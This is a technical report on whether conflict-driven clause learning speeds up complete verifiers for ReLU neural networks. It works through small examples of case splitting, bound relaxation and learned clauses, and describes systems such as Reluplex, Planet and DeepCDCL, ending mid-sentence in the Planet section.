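# Does conflict-driven clause learning help when neural network verifiers split on ReLU activations?

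## What are ReLU case splitting and conflict-driven clause learning?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network cannot produce a forbidden output on any input from a given region. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for prototype networks of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for instance, that the networks' advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruding aircraft is far enough away. Testing cannot prove such a claim, because the region contains infinitely many inputs. A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or an input that produces a forbidden output.

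Complete verifiers for networks with ReLU activations, a very common type of artificial neuron, work by search. They assume that some neurons are on and others off, check whether a violation is still possible, and backtrack if it is not. SAT solvers, which decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a Boolean formula true, search in much the same way. These solvers became far more powerful around 2000, largely because they began to record the reason for each failure. This technique is called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), and since 2017 several groups have tried to apply it to neural network verification.

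### Phases and queries

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron forms a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result $z$ through the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. In its active phase, $z \ge 0$ and the output equals $z$; in its inactive phase, $z \le 0$ and the output is 0. The phases overlap at $z=0$, where both give an output of 0. The neuron is a linear function within each phase, but verification is difficult because the phase is unknown.

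Here is a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

On the input $(1, 0.5)$ both neurons are active and $y = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2$. On $(-1, 0.5)$ both are inactive and $y = 0$.

A verification query consists of an input region and a region of undesired outputs. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, write it as a pair $(\mathcal{X}, \mathcal{Y})$ and ask whether some $x \in \mathcal{X}$ has $f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$, where $f$ is the function the network computes. The answer is SAT if such an input exists and UNSAT, the desired answer, if none does. For an image classifier, $\mathcal{X}$ might be a small box around one photograph and $\mathcal{Y}$ the outputs in which some other class scores highest. For the small network,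 the query is whether the output can reach 2.5 when both inputs range over $[-1,1]$.

### Bounds, and case splits where the bounds are too loose

If every neuron's phase is known, the network is a single affine function, and the query is easy to answer with a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. But *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that $N$ neurons have up to $2^N$ combinations of phases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations.

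So verifiers begin with bound propagation, a fast method that computes lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. With plain intervals, $z_1$ and $z_2$ both lie in $[-2,2]$, both ReLU outputs lie in $[0,2]$, and $y$ lies in $[0,4]$. This range does not exclude $y = 2.5$. The bound is loose because it includes the case where both neurons output 2 at once, although $z_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $z_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$.

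A relaxation keeps track of some of that dependence. When the bounds on $z$ are $l < 0 < u$, one can replace the bent graph of the ReLU by the triangle that encloses it. Writing $h$ for the neuron's output,

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

With $l=-2$ and $u=2$ the upper edge is $h \le (z+2)/2$. Adding the two neurons gives

$$y \le \frac{z_1 + 2}{2} + \frac{z_2 + 2}{2} = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

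The input $x_2$ has cancelled out, and the bound has dropped from 4 to 3. This bound is sound, meaning that no actual output exceeds it, but 3 is above 2.5, so the query is still undecided.

Both neurons here are *unstable*, meaning that their bounds allow either phase. If the first neuron had an added constant of 3, $z_1$ would lie in $[1,5]$, so the neuron would always be active and the verifier could treat it as a linear function with no loss of precision. The verifier needs to search only over the phases of unstable neurons. The number of unstable neurons depends on the network, the size of the input region, and how tight the bounds are.

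The verifier now makes a case split, which replaces the problem with two subproblems, one for each phase of a chosen neuron. In this example, it chooses the first neuron.

- If it is inactive, it contributes 0, so $y$ is the output of the second neuron alone, which is at most 2. No violation is possible, and the subproblem is UNSAT.
- If it is active, it contributes exactly $x_1 + x_2$. The second neuron still needs its triangle, and $y \le (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2 + 2)/2 = 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1 \le 3$. That settles nothing, so the verifier splits on the second neuron too. If the second neuron is active, $y = 2x_1 \le 2$. If it is inactive, $y = x_1 + x_2 \le 2$. Both subproblems are UNSAT.

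Every branch is UNSAT, so the query is UNSAT. The largest output the network can produce is 2. If the question had been whether $y$ can reach 1.5, the search would have stopped with the answer SAT once it found the input $(1,1)$, which gives output 2, even if other branches remained.

Alternating case splits with bound computations in this way is called *branch and bound*. The verifier drops a subproblem as soon as the computed bound settles it, so it rarely has to fix the phase of every neuron. In larger networks, a split also tightens the bounds of other neurons and may leave them with only one possible phase, so the verifier doesn't need to split on them.

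Assuming that the first neuron is active also restricts the inputs to $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, which the calculation above did not use. This restriction would not have helped here, since the worst case $(1,1)$ satisfies it, but it can help elsewhere. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that ordinary linear bound propagation cannot take such split constraints into account. A method called β-CROWN includes them through additional multipliers, which it optimises to make the bound as tight as possible. It is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 round of the field's annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of that tool as bound propagation on graphics processors combined with branch and bound.

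### How a SAT solver learns from a conflict

A SAT solver works on a formula in a fixed shape: a list of clauses that must all be true, each of them an "or" of literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The University of Washington's *CDCL*, a set of course notes, traces the method on a formula with six clauses and eight variables, here $p_1$ to $p_8$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
c_1 &= \neg p_1 \lor p_2 \lor \neg p_4 & c_4 &= p_4 \lor p_5 \lor p_6\\
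c_2 &= \neg p_1 \lor \neg p_2 \lor p_3 & c_5 &= \neg p_5 \lor p_7\\
c_3 &= \neg p_3 \lor \neg p_4 & c_6 &= \neg p_6 \lor p_7 \lor \neg p_8
\end{aligned}
$$

The solver starts with a *decision*, a guess: $p_1$ is true. This is decision level 1. Next it looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false, because the remaining literal then has to be true. Repeating that step until nothing more follows is *unit propagation*. So far nothing follows. The solver guesses that $p_8$ is true (level 2), and again nothing follows. It guesses that $p_7$ is false (level 3), and now unit propagation runs through most of the formula:

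| Clause | Already false in it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| $c_5$ | $p_7$ | $p_5$ is false |
| $c_6$ | $p_7$, $\neg p_8$ | $p_6$ is false |
| $c_4$ | $p_5$, $p_6$ | $p_4$ is true |
| $c_3$ | $\neg p_4$ | $p_3$ is false |
| $c_1$ | $\neg p_1$, $\neg p_4$ | $p_2$ is true |
| $c_2$ | all three literals | conflict |

An older solver would undo the last guess, try $p_7$ true, and forget the episode. A CDCL solver first works out why it failed. The raw material is the *implication graph*, which has a node for every assignment and arrows leading into each derived assignment from the ones that forced it. Going backwards from the conflict, the solver merges the falsified clause with the clauses that forced its literals. Merging $c_2$ with $c_1$ eliminates $p_2$ and leaves $\neg p_1 \lor p_3 \lor \neg p_4$. Merging that with $c_3$ eliminates $p_3$ and leaves

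$$\neg p_1 \lor \neg p_4.$$

This is the *learned clause*. The solver stops here because only one literal, $\neg p_4$, still comes from the latest decision level. Every chain of consequences from the guess about $p_7$ to the conflict passes through $p_4$, so the clause can use $\neg p_4$ without including the assignments that led to $p_4$.

The solver then *backjumps*. The learned clause contains variables from level 1 ($p_1$) and level 3 ($p_4$), so the solver returns directly to level 1, discarding its guess about $p_8$. The clause now has one unassigned literal, so unit propagation sets $p_4$ to false. The solver soon finds that all six clauses hold with $p_5$ and $p_7$ true and $p_2$ false.

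The learned clause also helps in branches the solver has not yet explored. One example is the branch in which $p_1$ and $p_7$ are both true, which the older solver explores next. None of the six original clauses forces a value on $p_4$ there, so a solver without the learned clause may well guess that $p_4$ is true, derive $p_3$ false from $c_3$ and $p_2$ true from $c_1$, and find $c_2$ false again. The learned clause immediately forces $p_4$ to be false.

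Shorter clauses exclude more assignments. The solver could have learned the negation of its three guesses, $\neg p_1 \lor \neg p_8 \lor p_7$, which is equally valid. That clause excludes 32 of the 256 possible assignments, while the two-literal clause excludes 64. A long clause also goes unused for longer, because unit propagation can use it only when all but one of its literals are false. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) reports that large learned clauses are known to prune little and can take more work to maintain than they save. Solvers therefore delete many of them.

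Adding a learned clause never removes a solution. Making the assignments that the clause forbids and then propagating always reproduces the conflict, so the clause follows logically from the formula. Lecture notes from Aalto University give an example of an unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses and six variables. After three guesses and three learned clauses, the solver reaches a conflict at level 0, where no guess is in force. It has no guess left to undo, so it returns UNSAT.

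Two more techniques in SAT solvers depend on learning. Solvers prefer to branch on variables that have appeared in recent conflicts, which keeps the search in the part of the problem where conflicts arise. They also *restart*, which means that from time to time they abandon all current guesses and begin again, keeping the learned clauses. Marques-Silva and colleagues explain that an unlucky early guess can trap a solver in a region that takes exponentially longer to search than the rest, and that after a restart the solver can use what it has learned to reorder its guesses.

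### From Boolean formulas to networks: CDCL(T)

SAT solvers cannot handle the real numbers in a neural network. The standard solution is an architecture called DPLL(T), which Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006) described in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*. DPLL is an older search procedure, and the T stands for a theory, such as linear arithmetic over the real numbers. Kroening and Strichman note in *From Propositional to Quantifier-Free Theories* that the architecture builds on CDCL solvers and is not called CDCL(T) only for historical reasons. Much recent work does call it CDCL(T).

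CDCL(T) combines a SAT solver with a theory solver. The SAT solver assigns truth values to variables in a Boolean abstraction of the problem. The theory solver translates those values into arithmetic constraints and checks whether they can all hold together. If they cannot, it returns a conflicting set of truth values, and the SAT solver learns a clause that rules out that set, backjumps and continues. The theory solver can also return values that follow from the current ones, which the SAT solver then assigns without branching on them.

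In a ReLU network, each neuron receives one Boolean variable $r_i$, which is true for the active phase and false for the inactive phase. A case split is then a decision, and a *conflict* is a set of phase choices under which no input can violate the property. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) implements this scheme with CaDiCaL as the SAT solver and the network verifier Marabou as the theory solver. Only the phases become Boolean variables; the weights, bounds and property stay in Marabou. The two programs communicate through IPASIR-UP (Fazekas, Niemetz and colleagues, 2023), an interface for outside programs to inspect and influence a running SAT solver.

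The same loop works on the small network from above. Suppose the SAT solver guesses $r_1$ (first neuron active). The theory solver computes the bound $y \le 3$ and finds no conflict. The SAT solver then guesses $\neg r_2$ (second neuron inactive), the bound falls to 2, and the theory solver reports a conflict. The solver can record the clause $\neg r_1 \lor r_2$. This *full-path clause* lists every case split on the way down, and on its own it excludes only the subproblem that has just failed. But the first neuron's phase was irrelevant. With the second neuron at 0, $y$ equals the output of the first neuron, which never exceeds 2 in either phase. So $\neg r_2$ alone causes the conflict, and the *shortened clause* is $r_2$. The solver can backjump to the top and treat the second neuron as active for the rest of the search.

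In a network this small, the shortened clause saves no work. The solver must still refute $r_1$ and then $\neg r_1$, so it needs three failed checks, as many as the plain tree had leaves. With hundreds of unstable neurons, a clause of one or two literals could in principle rule out very many subproblems.

The example also shows how verification differs from ordinary SAT solving. The constraints in the six-clause formula were written out, and the solver could trace the cause of the conflict through the implication graph. In NeuralSAT, the verifier that Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) describe in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, the Boolean formula starts with clauses of the form $r_i \lor \neg r_i$. These are true whatever the phases are, and they don't connect any neuron to another. The theory solver therefore has to work out how one phase constrains another, using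 a calculation that may involve every weight in the network. Finding the few phases that caused an UNSAT result is a separate problem, and the systems that attempt clause learning differ mostly in how they approach it.

### Why researchers expected it to work

Both searches explore a tree of binary choices, with a fast deduction step at each node. The underlying problems are also equally hard in the worst case. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, and Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete too. Verification is in NP because fixing the phases turns the query into a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly, so a correct guess of the phases is easy to check. It is NP-hard because Boolean formulas can be translated into networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that the problem is hard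 even with one layer. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) showed that it is also hard for networks with only ReLU activations, and filled a gap in an earlier argument that the problem is in NP.

SAT solvers became industrial tools even though SAT is NP-complete. In *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023) credit this change to two programs. GRASP combined conflict analysis, learning and backjumping, and Chaff made the combination fast on large inputs. On formulas from hardware and software checking, with tens of thousands of variables and clauses, such solvers were up to a hundred times faster than any other approach. Better algorithms have contributed more to the progress since then than faster computers have, according to an experiment Fichte and colleagues cite that compared new solvers on twenty-year-old machines with twenty-year-old solvers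 on new machines.

Duong and colleagues use this history to argue that the early network verifiers, by handling ReLUs inside the theory solver, gave up the techniques that let solvers for arithmetic formulas scale: clause learning, restarts and the passing back of implied values. Isac and colleagues likewise want network verification to draw on decades of experience with CDCL(T). The precedent is strong, but it comes from formulas that engineers derived from circuits and programs, and trained networks may not share their structure. NP-completeness doesn't show that they do, because it concerns only the worst case.

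### What "help" can mean

Researchers have measured the benefit in at least three ways, which can disagree. The most direct measure is whether learned clauses reduce the number of subproblems the verifier visits. Another, used by Elsaleh and colleagues, is how often stored conflicts close a subproblem or fix a phase. The third is running time. Each clause takes time to extract, store and check, so a search with fewer subproblems can still be slower. This overhead matters especially for verifiers that bound many subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor, because skipping one subproblem saves them little time.

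Elsaleh and colleagues also report running time, which reflects both sides of that trade. The third measure is the number of queries solved before a time limit. The verification competition scores tools this way. In 2026 it gave 10 points for a correct answer, subtracted 150 for a wrong one, and gave no points for solving a query faster within the limit. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, also count solved queries. Their method tests each phase of each unstable neuron in advance to see what it forces, and it proves up to 34% more instances UNSAT.

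Each of these numbers also depends on the baseline. Running the same verifier with learning on and off isolates the effect of the clauses, while a comparison of two different verifiers also includes the effects of their bounds, hardware and choice of splits. NeuralSAT came fourth in the 2026 competition, but we can't tell from that placing what its learned clauses contributed, because the tools ranked near it also differ from it in almost every other component.

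## Why does recording a failed branch add nothing inside one search tree?

The simplest way to add clause learning to a verifier is to record a full-path clause each time a subproblem is UNSAT. This takes almost no extra work, because the verifier already stores the splits that led to the subproblem. *DeepCDCL* (2024), which combines the SAT solver Z3 with Marabou, includes this step. When a search path fails, the program adds the negation of that path to the Boolean formula.

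However, a full-path clause never rules anything out within the tree where the failure happened. A short proof shows this for every network, property and method of computing bounds.

### The proof

Suppose the verifier has made the splits $d_1, \dots, d_k$, in that order from the root, and has found the resulting subproblem to be UNSAT. Each $d_i$ is a phase choice, such as "neuron 7 is active", and $\neg d_i$ is the opposite choice. The full-path clause is

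$$\neg d_1 \lor \neg d_2 \lor \dots \lor \neg d_k.$$

An open subproblem is a leaf of the current tree that the verifier still has to settle. Its path and the failed path start at the same root but end at different leaves, so they must separate at some split, say the $i$-th. The two branches of that split are the two phases of a single neuron. The failed path took $d_i$, so the other path took $\neg d_i$. Since $\neg d_i$ is one of the literals in the clause, the clause is already true in the open subproblem and stays true in everything below it.

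A clause that is already true has no effect. A clause triggers unit propagation only when one literal is unassigned and all the others are false, and it closes a subproblem only when all its literals are false there.

The proof relies only on the two branches of a split excluding each other. *Backtracking Search Algorithms* (van Beek, 2006), a survey of search methods for constraint problems, lists this as a standard requirement, along with the branches covering all cases. The proof holds for any order of visiting subproblems, and even if the verifier splits on different neurons in different branches. An input with $z = 0$ belongs to both phases of a neuron, but the proof still holds because it concerns the phases the verifier has assigned, not the inputs.

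A depth-first solver in the CDCL style keeps no list of open subproblems and uses the learned clause to decide how far to backtrack. With a full-path clause, it returns to the point just after $d_{k-1}$, where $\neg d_k$ is the only literal unassigned in the clause, and unit propagation then makes $\neg d_k$ true. This puts the solver at the sibling of the failed subproblem, where ordinary backtracking would have gone next.

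### Combining the clauses does not help either

In the SAT example with six clauses, the solver merged longer clauses into a short learned one. One might hope to merge many idle full-path clauses into a useful one in the same way.

In an open subproblem, every full-path clause recorded so far is true, whatever phases the remaining neurons have. Anything that follows logically from those clauses, alone or combined, is therefore also true for all of those phases and cannot exclude any of them.

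Merging can still make the clauses shorter. Suppose the verifier refutes the path $a, b$ and later the path $a, \neg b, c$. Merging the clauses from these two paths eliminates $b$ and leaves $\neg a \lor \neg c$. *Nogood Recording from Restarts* uses this to shorten the clauses it takes from a search path. In its worked example, a path of six choices yields a clause with three literals. But within the tree, dropping $b$ could matter only in the branch with $a$ and $b$, which the verifier has already closed.

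A SAT solver avoids this problem because it also merges in clauses of the original formula. A network verifier has no such clauses, so the extra information has to come from the network's arithmetic.

### Researchers have noticed this before

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, make the same point about network verification. Their method, BICCOS, turns failed subproblems into linear inequalities. In their example, the verifier finds that neurons 1 and 3 cannot both be inactive. If $r_i$ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, this becomes

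$$r_1 + r_3 \ge 1.$$

(The paper writes $z_i$ for these indicators, but this report uses $z$ for a neuron's input.) In the half of the tree where neuron 1 is active, $r_1 = 1$, so the inequality holds whether or not neuron 3 is active. In the only other open subproblem, neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 3 is active, so $r_3 = 1$ and the inequality holds again. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such inequalities don't help a regular branch-and-bound search unless the verifier first strengthens them.

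The observation is much older in constraint satisfaction, the problem of choosing values for variables under restrictions. In *Dead-end driven learning* (1994), Frost and Dechter wrote that recording the whole failed assignment is pointless "because this state will not recur". They added that smaller subsets of the assignment may well recur and are worth recording.

van Beek illustrates the difference with the puzzle of placing six queens on a six-by-six board so that none attacks another. A search that puts the first three queens in rows 2, 5 and 3 of their columns reaches a dead end. Recording all three positions is useless. But any two of them already make the puzzle unsolvable, and so does the second queen alone, or the third alone. A standard propagation method can discover the pairs, while the single queens take stronger reasoning to find.

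### An example with three splits

Suppose a verifier splits on neurons A, B and C in turn, choosing phases $a$, $b$ and $c$, and finds the resulting subproblem UNSAT. Three subproblems remain open: $a, b, \neg c$ (the sibling of the failed one), $a, \neg b$, and $\neg a$. The table shows what the full clause does in each, and what a shorter clause would do if the verifier could show that one of the splits was unnecessary.

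| Open subproblem | Full clause $\neg a \lor \neg b \lor \neg c$ | Without $b$: $\neg a \lor \neg c$ | Without $c$: $\neg a \lor \neg b$ | Without $a$: $\neg b \lor \neg c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, \neg c$ | already true | already true | false, so the subproblem closes | already true |
| $a, \neg b$ | already true | forces $\neg c$ | already true | already true |
| $\neg a$ | already true | already true | already true | no effect yet |

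The full clause has no effect anywhere in the tree. If $a$ and $c$ alone cause the conflict, the shortened clause fixes neuron C in the branch where the verifier reversed $b$, so the verifier skips the untried combination $a, \neg b, c$. If $a$ and $b$ are enough, the sibling branch $a, b, \neg c$ closes at once. If $b$ and $c$ are enough, the clause also applies to the half of the tree under $\neg a$, but it has no effect there until the verifier knows the phase of B or C.

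The same pattern holds for paths of any length. A shortened clause can act only in subproblems that left the failed path at a split the clause no longer mentions. What happens there depends on how many of the clause's literals come from splits further down the failed path:

- With none, the subproblem closes.
- With one, unit propagation fixes a phase.
- With two or more, the clause has to wait until further splits or tighter bounds make all but one of them false.

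This makes it hard to prune much by removing a single split; the clause has to lose most of its literals. Suppose a failed path has 20 splits. If the verifier can drop only the first, the clause becomes relevant to half of the search space, but 18 of its 19 remaining literals must become false before it fixes a ReLU's phase. If the verifier can drop only the nineteenth, the clause fixes a phase immediately, but in a subproblem that is already 19 splits deep.

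Finding such clauses can take more time than it saves. Frost and Dechter measured this on random constraint problems with 50 variables, each with three possible values. Their baseline solver, which used backjumping but recorded nothing, took 1.3 seconds on average.

| What the solver recorded | Average number of variables in a recorded conflict | Dead ends | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 2,205 | 1.3 |
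| Conflicts read off from which variables share a constraint | 20.6 | 5,107 | 11.5 |
| Conflicts already computed for backjumping | 4.6 | 437 | 0.37 |
| All minimal conflicts | 4.2 | 333 | 44.8 |

The long conflicts made the solver about nine times slower, while the short ones that took almost no extra computation to find made it more than three times faster. Requiring the smallest possible conflicts removed about a hundred more dead ends, but the solver then took about 120 times as long as it did with the easily found ones. The same trade-off between shorter conflicts and the time spent finding them applies to neural networks. The numbers don't carry over, because these problems are very different and a single bound computation in a neural network takes much more work than a single constraint check.

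### Backjumping is a special case of shortening

Suppose the verifier drops some splits from the end of the failed path, leaving $d_j$ as the deepest split in the clause. All the clause's literals are then false once the path reaches $d_j$. Every open subproblem below that point closes, and the search can go straight to the other phase of $d_j$, which is called backjumping. If the verifier drops no splits from the end, $j = k$ and it backtracks one step as usual.

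The last split is hard to drop immediately after a branch fails. In the example, the verifier normally computes bounds for $a, b$ first, and splits on C only if those bounds are too loose to prove $a, b$ UNSAT. If the proof that $a, b, c$ is UNSAT did not use $c$, the same proof would have worked for $a, b$ before the split. The verifier can therefore drop $c$ only if its check is now stronger, or if the earlier bound computation missed a proof it could have found.

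Backjumping is more likely after both phases of a neuron have failed. Write $J(p)$ for the conflict that the verifier has found at a node $p$. In van Beek's account, the conflict at a node is the union of the conflicts of its branches, without the split itself:

$$J(p) = \bigl(J(p \cup \{c\}) \setminus \{c\}\bigr) \cup \bigl(J(p \cup \{\neg c\}) \setminus \{\neg c\}\bigr).$$

Let $p$ be the node $a, b$. If the two failures have the conflicts $\{a, c\}$ and $\{a, \neg c\}$, their union after removing $c$ and $\neg c$ is $\{a\}$. Neuron B played no part in either failure, so the verifier can skip the branch $a, \neg b$, however large it would have become, and go to $\neg a$. If the verifier records full paths instead, the conflicts are $\{a, b, c\}$ and $\{a, b, \neg c\}$, and the same step gives $\{a, b\}$, the full path to $p$. The deepest split in it is $b$, so the verifier goes to $a, \neg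 b$, as it would with plain backtracking. This happens at every level of the tree, so a solver that learns only full-path clauses visits exactly the same subproblems as plain backtracking and also has to store the clauses.

### Ways to make a recorded failure useful

One remedy is to shorten the clause. To do this, the verifier has to identify which splits the conflict needed, and it can't do so from a bound computation that returns only a number. Van Beek describes a similar difficulty with large constraints that a solver treats as black boxes, where the recorded conflicts soon contain nearly all the variables and become of little use for learning or backjumping. *DeepCDCL* looks for a smaller conflict by solving further linear programs, and Isac and colleagues keep only the splits that appear in the proof of infeasibility.

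Another option is to use the clause in a different tree. The redundancy proof compares two paths through the same tree, so it no longer applies once the search starts again. Suppose a new tree begins with neuron C and then splits on A. After $c$ and $a$, the full clause $\neg a \lor \neg b \lor \neg c$ has one open literal and forces $\neg b$. Even a new tree with the same splits in the same order benefits, because it has not yet ruled out the failed combination. The gain is limited because a full-path clause mainly saves the verifier from repeating a refutation, while a shortened clause also covers combinations the verifier has never examined.

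A new tree can come from a restart, which Lecoutre and colleagues use, or from a later query about the same network, as in Elsaleh and colleagues' work. Elsaleh and colleagues also pass each new conflict to the SAT solver for the current query. They don't require conflicts to be minimal, and the proof above implies that a conflict consisting of the whole path has no effect until the next query.

The clause can also serve as a linear inequality in the relaxation, where the indicators $r_i$ may take fractional values between 0 and 1. Suppose $b$ and $c$ are both active phases and the verifier has shown that they conflict regardless of $a$. In the branch $\neg a$, before either neuron's phase is fixed, unit propagation cannot use the clause, but the inequality $r_B + r_C \le 1$ already excludes relaxed solutions such as one in which both indicators equal 0.8. This may tighten the bound enough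 to close the subproblem without splitting on either neuron. Zhou and colleagues see this as an advantage over CDCL, which cannot efficiently use its conflicts to tighten bounds.

Turning a clause into an inequality can help only if the conflict is also shortened or the inequality is used in a new tree. When the clause records a full path, each open subproblem in the same tree has already fixed one of the indicators at the value that satisfies the inequality, and fractional values for the other indicators cannot change that.

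## How did Reluplex, Planet and DeepCDCL find the cause of a conflict?

Researchers could already shorten clauses for linear arithmetic before they began to verify ReLU networks. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers are general-purpose programs built on CDCL(T), and their theory solvers can return a small contradictory subset of the linear constraints as the conflict. SMT solvers accept a ReLU network with a linear property as a formula, so the simplest approach is to give them the whole network.

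### General solvers learn clauses and still fail on networks

Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, tried something close to this in 2010 for networks whose neurons use the smooth logistic function. They cut each neuron's input range into steps of width $p$ and replaced the curve over each step with a box. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4, so the curve rises by at most $p/4$ over a step, and they used this bound to set the height of the boxes. This turned the network into a Boolean combination of linear constraints, which they gave to the solver HySAT. When HySAT found a violation, they ran the input through the real network. If it behaved correctly, they made $p$ smaller and tried again.

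Their test network predicts one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from six joint angles. Proving that the prediction stays within ±0.6 metres took one round and 0.79 seconds. Proving the tighter bound of ±0.575 metres took eleven rounds and 6.16 seconds. According to Katz and colleagues, this line of work only reached networks with at most 20 hidden neurons.

Katz and colleagues then tested newer solvers on two of the much larger ACAS Xu networks. They used eight simple queries, each about whether one output can reach a given value, with a four-hour limit per query.

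| Solver | Queries solved, out of 8 | Seconds per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 |

The first four are SMT solvers, and Gurobi is a commercial solver for linear and integer programs. All eight queries were SAT, so a solver needed to find only one suitable input. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' results to their exact arithmetic, which is much slower than floating point, and to their lack of direct support for ReLUs. In preliminary experiments by Isac and colleagues, cvc5, the successor to CVC4, did not solve any ACAS Xu query within two hours.

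The small network with two inputs shows why the missing ReLU support matters for clause learning. In the plain encoding, each neuron satisfies either $z \ge 0$ and $h = z$, or $z \le 0$ and $h = 0$. The theory solver has no constraint on $h$ until the SAT solver picks one of these phases. Suppose the query is again whether $y = h_1 + h_2$ can reach 2.5, and the SAT solver first tries making the first neuron inactive. Then $h_1 = 0$, but $h_2$ can still be any number, so there is no conflict until the solver also picks a phase for the second neuron. All four combinations of phases lead to a conflict, and each conflict includes both phases, because dropping either one would leave that neuron's output unconstrained. With the triangle relaxation, the verifier needed only three failed checks, and one neuron's phase was enough for some of the conflicts.

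In a larger network with this encoding, a conflict with the property has to include every neuron in the last hidden layer that feeds the relevant output. The resulting clause is therefore long even if the theory solver returns the smallest possible conflict. Conflicts can be shorter when the phases contradict one another without reference to the property.

An experiment in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) supports this explanation. On 500 queries about a small network that predicts vehicle collisions, Yices was too slow for practical use. With the same clause learning, it became much faster when Ehlers added linear constraints that bound each neuron's output in advance.

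### Reluplex traced conflicts only to jump back

Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to avoid case splits where possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that repairs violated constraints as it moves from one candidate solution to the next. Reluplex stores each ReLU's input $z$ and output $h$ as separate variables and allows them to violate $h = \max(0, z)$ temporarily.

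The example in the Reluplex paper has one input $x$, two neurons with $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = -x$, and the output $y = h_1 + h_2$. The query is whether $y$ can lie between 0.5 and 1 when $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0.

1. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises $y$ to 0.5. The equation for $y$ then requires $h_1 = 0.5$.
2. Now $h_1 = 0.5$ while $z_1 = 0$, which breaks the first ReLU. Reluplex raises $z_1$ to 0.5.
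3. Since $z_1 = x$, the input becomes 0.5, and $z_2$ becomes −0.5. The second ReLU outputs 0, which matches $h_2$.

Every constraint now holds, so the answer is SAT, and Reluplex made no case split.

Repairs like these can repeat endlessly, so Reluplex counts them and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues chose this threshold by experiment. Reluplex also keeps deriving tighter bounds from the equations, and these bounds often leave a neuron with only one possible phase. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often fixed the phases of all the others.

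A conflict occurs when a variable's derived lower bound exceeds its upper bound. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the search finds a conflict when it is eight splits deep, but the conflict follows directly from the fifth split. Reluplex can then undo splits 8, 7 and 6 at once. This requires tracking the deepest split that each bound depends on.

This is backjumping, but Katz and colleagues don't describe Reluplex keeping a clause after the jump. If the same combination of phases causes a conflict in another branch, the solver therefore has to rediscover it. They don't report how often Reluplex jumped or how much time jumping saved. They list "advanced conflict analysis techniques" for reducing the number of case splits as future work.

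Reluplex tried to prove, for 45 networks, that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. It succeeded for 41 and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, and the deepest path in each search had 47 splits on average. If many of the failed branches depended on only three or four phases, short clauses could have avoided a lot of work.

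DeepCDCL and PICID both use the verifier Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Isac and colleagues write that most modern verifiers either mix the Boolean search with the arithmetic or separate them so completely that little information passes between them.

### Planet put a SAT solver in charge of the phases

Ehlers published Planet in the same year that Reluplex appeared. Planet searches with a version of the SAT solver MiniSat that Ehlers modified, and uses the linear programming solver GLPK to check the phases that MiniSat chooses. It also handles max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image classifiers.

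Before the search, Planet builds a relaxation of the whole network. It computes interval bounds for every neuron, encloses each ReLU in the triangle described earlier, and adds the requirement that the output violates the property. Then it solves two linear programs per neuron to find the smallest and largest values the neuron can take. The new bounds give narrower triangles, which can tighten the bounds again, so Planet repeats the process until the improvements become small.

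This can be surprisingly effective. In the small network, the first triangles give $y \le x_1 + 2$, so a violation with $y \ge 2.5$ requires $x_1 \ge 0.5$. Since $x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, both $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ must then be at least −0.5. The upper edge of each triangle drops to

$$h \le \frac{2\,(z + 0.5)}{2.5} = 0.8z + 0.4,$$

and adding the two neurons gives

$$y \le 0.8\,(z_1 + z_2) + 0.8 = 1.6x_1 + 0.8 \le 2.4.$$

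Planet shows that the query is UNSAT without any case splits. The earlier calculation needed two splits because it computed its bounds without assuming a violation.

If the query is still open, the search begins. It repeats the following steps:

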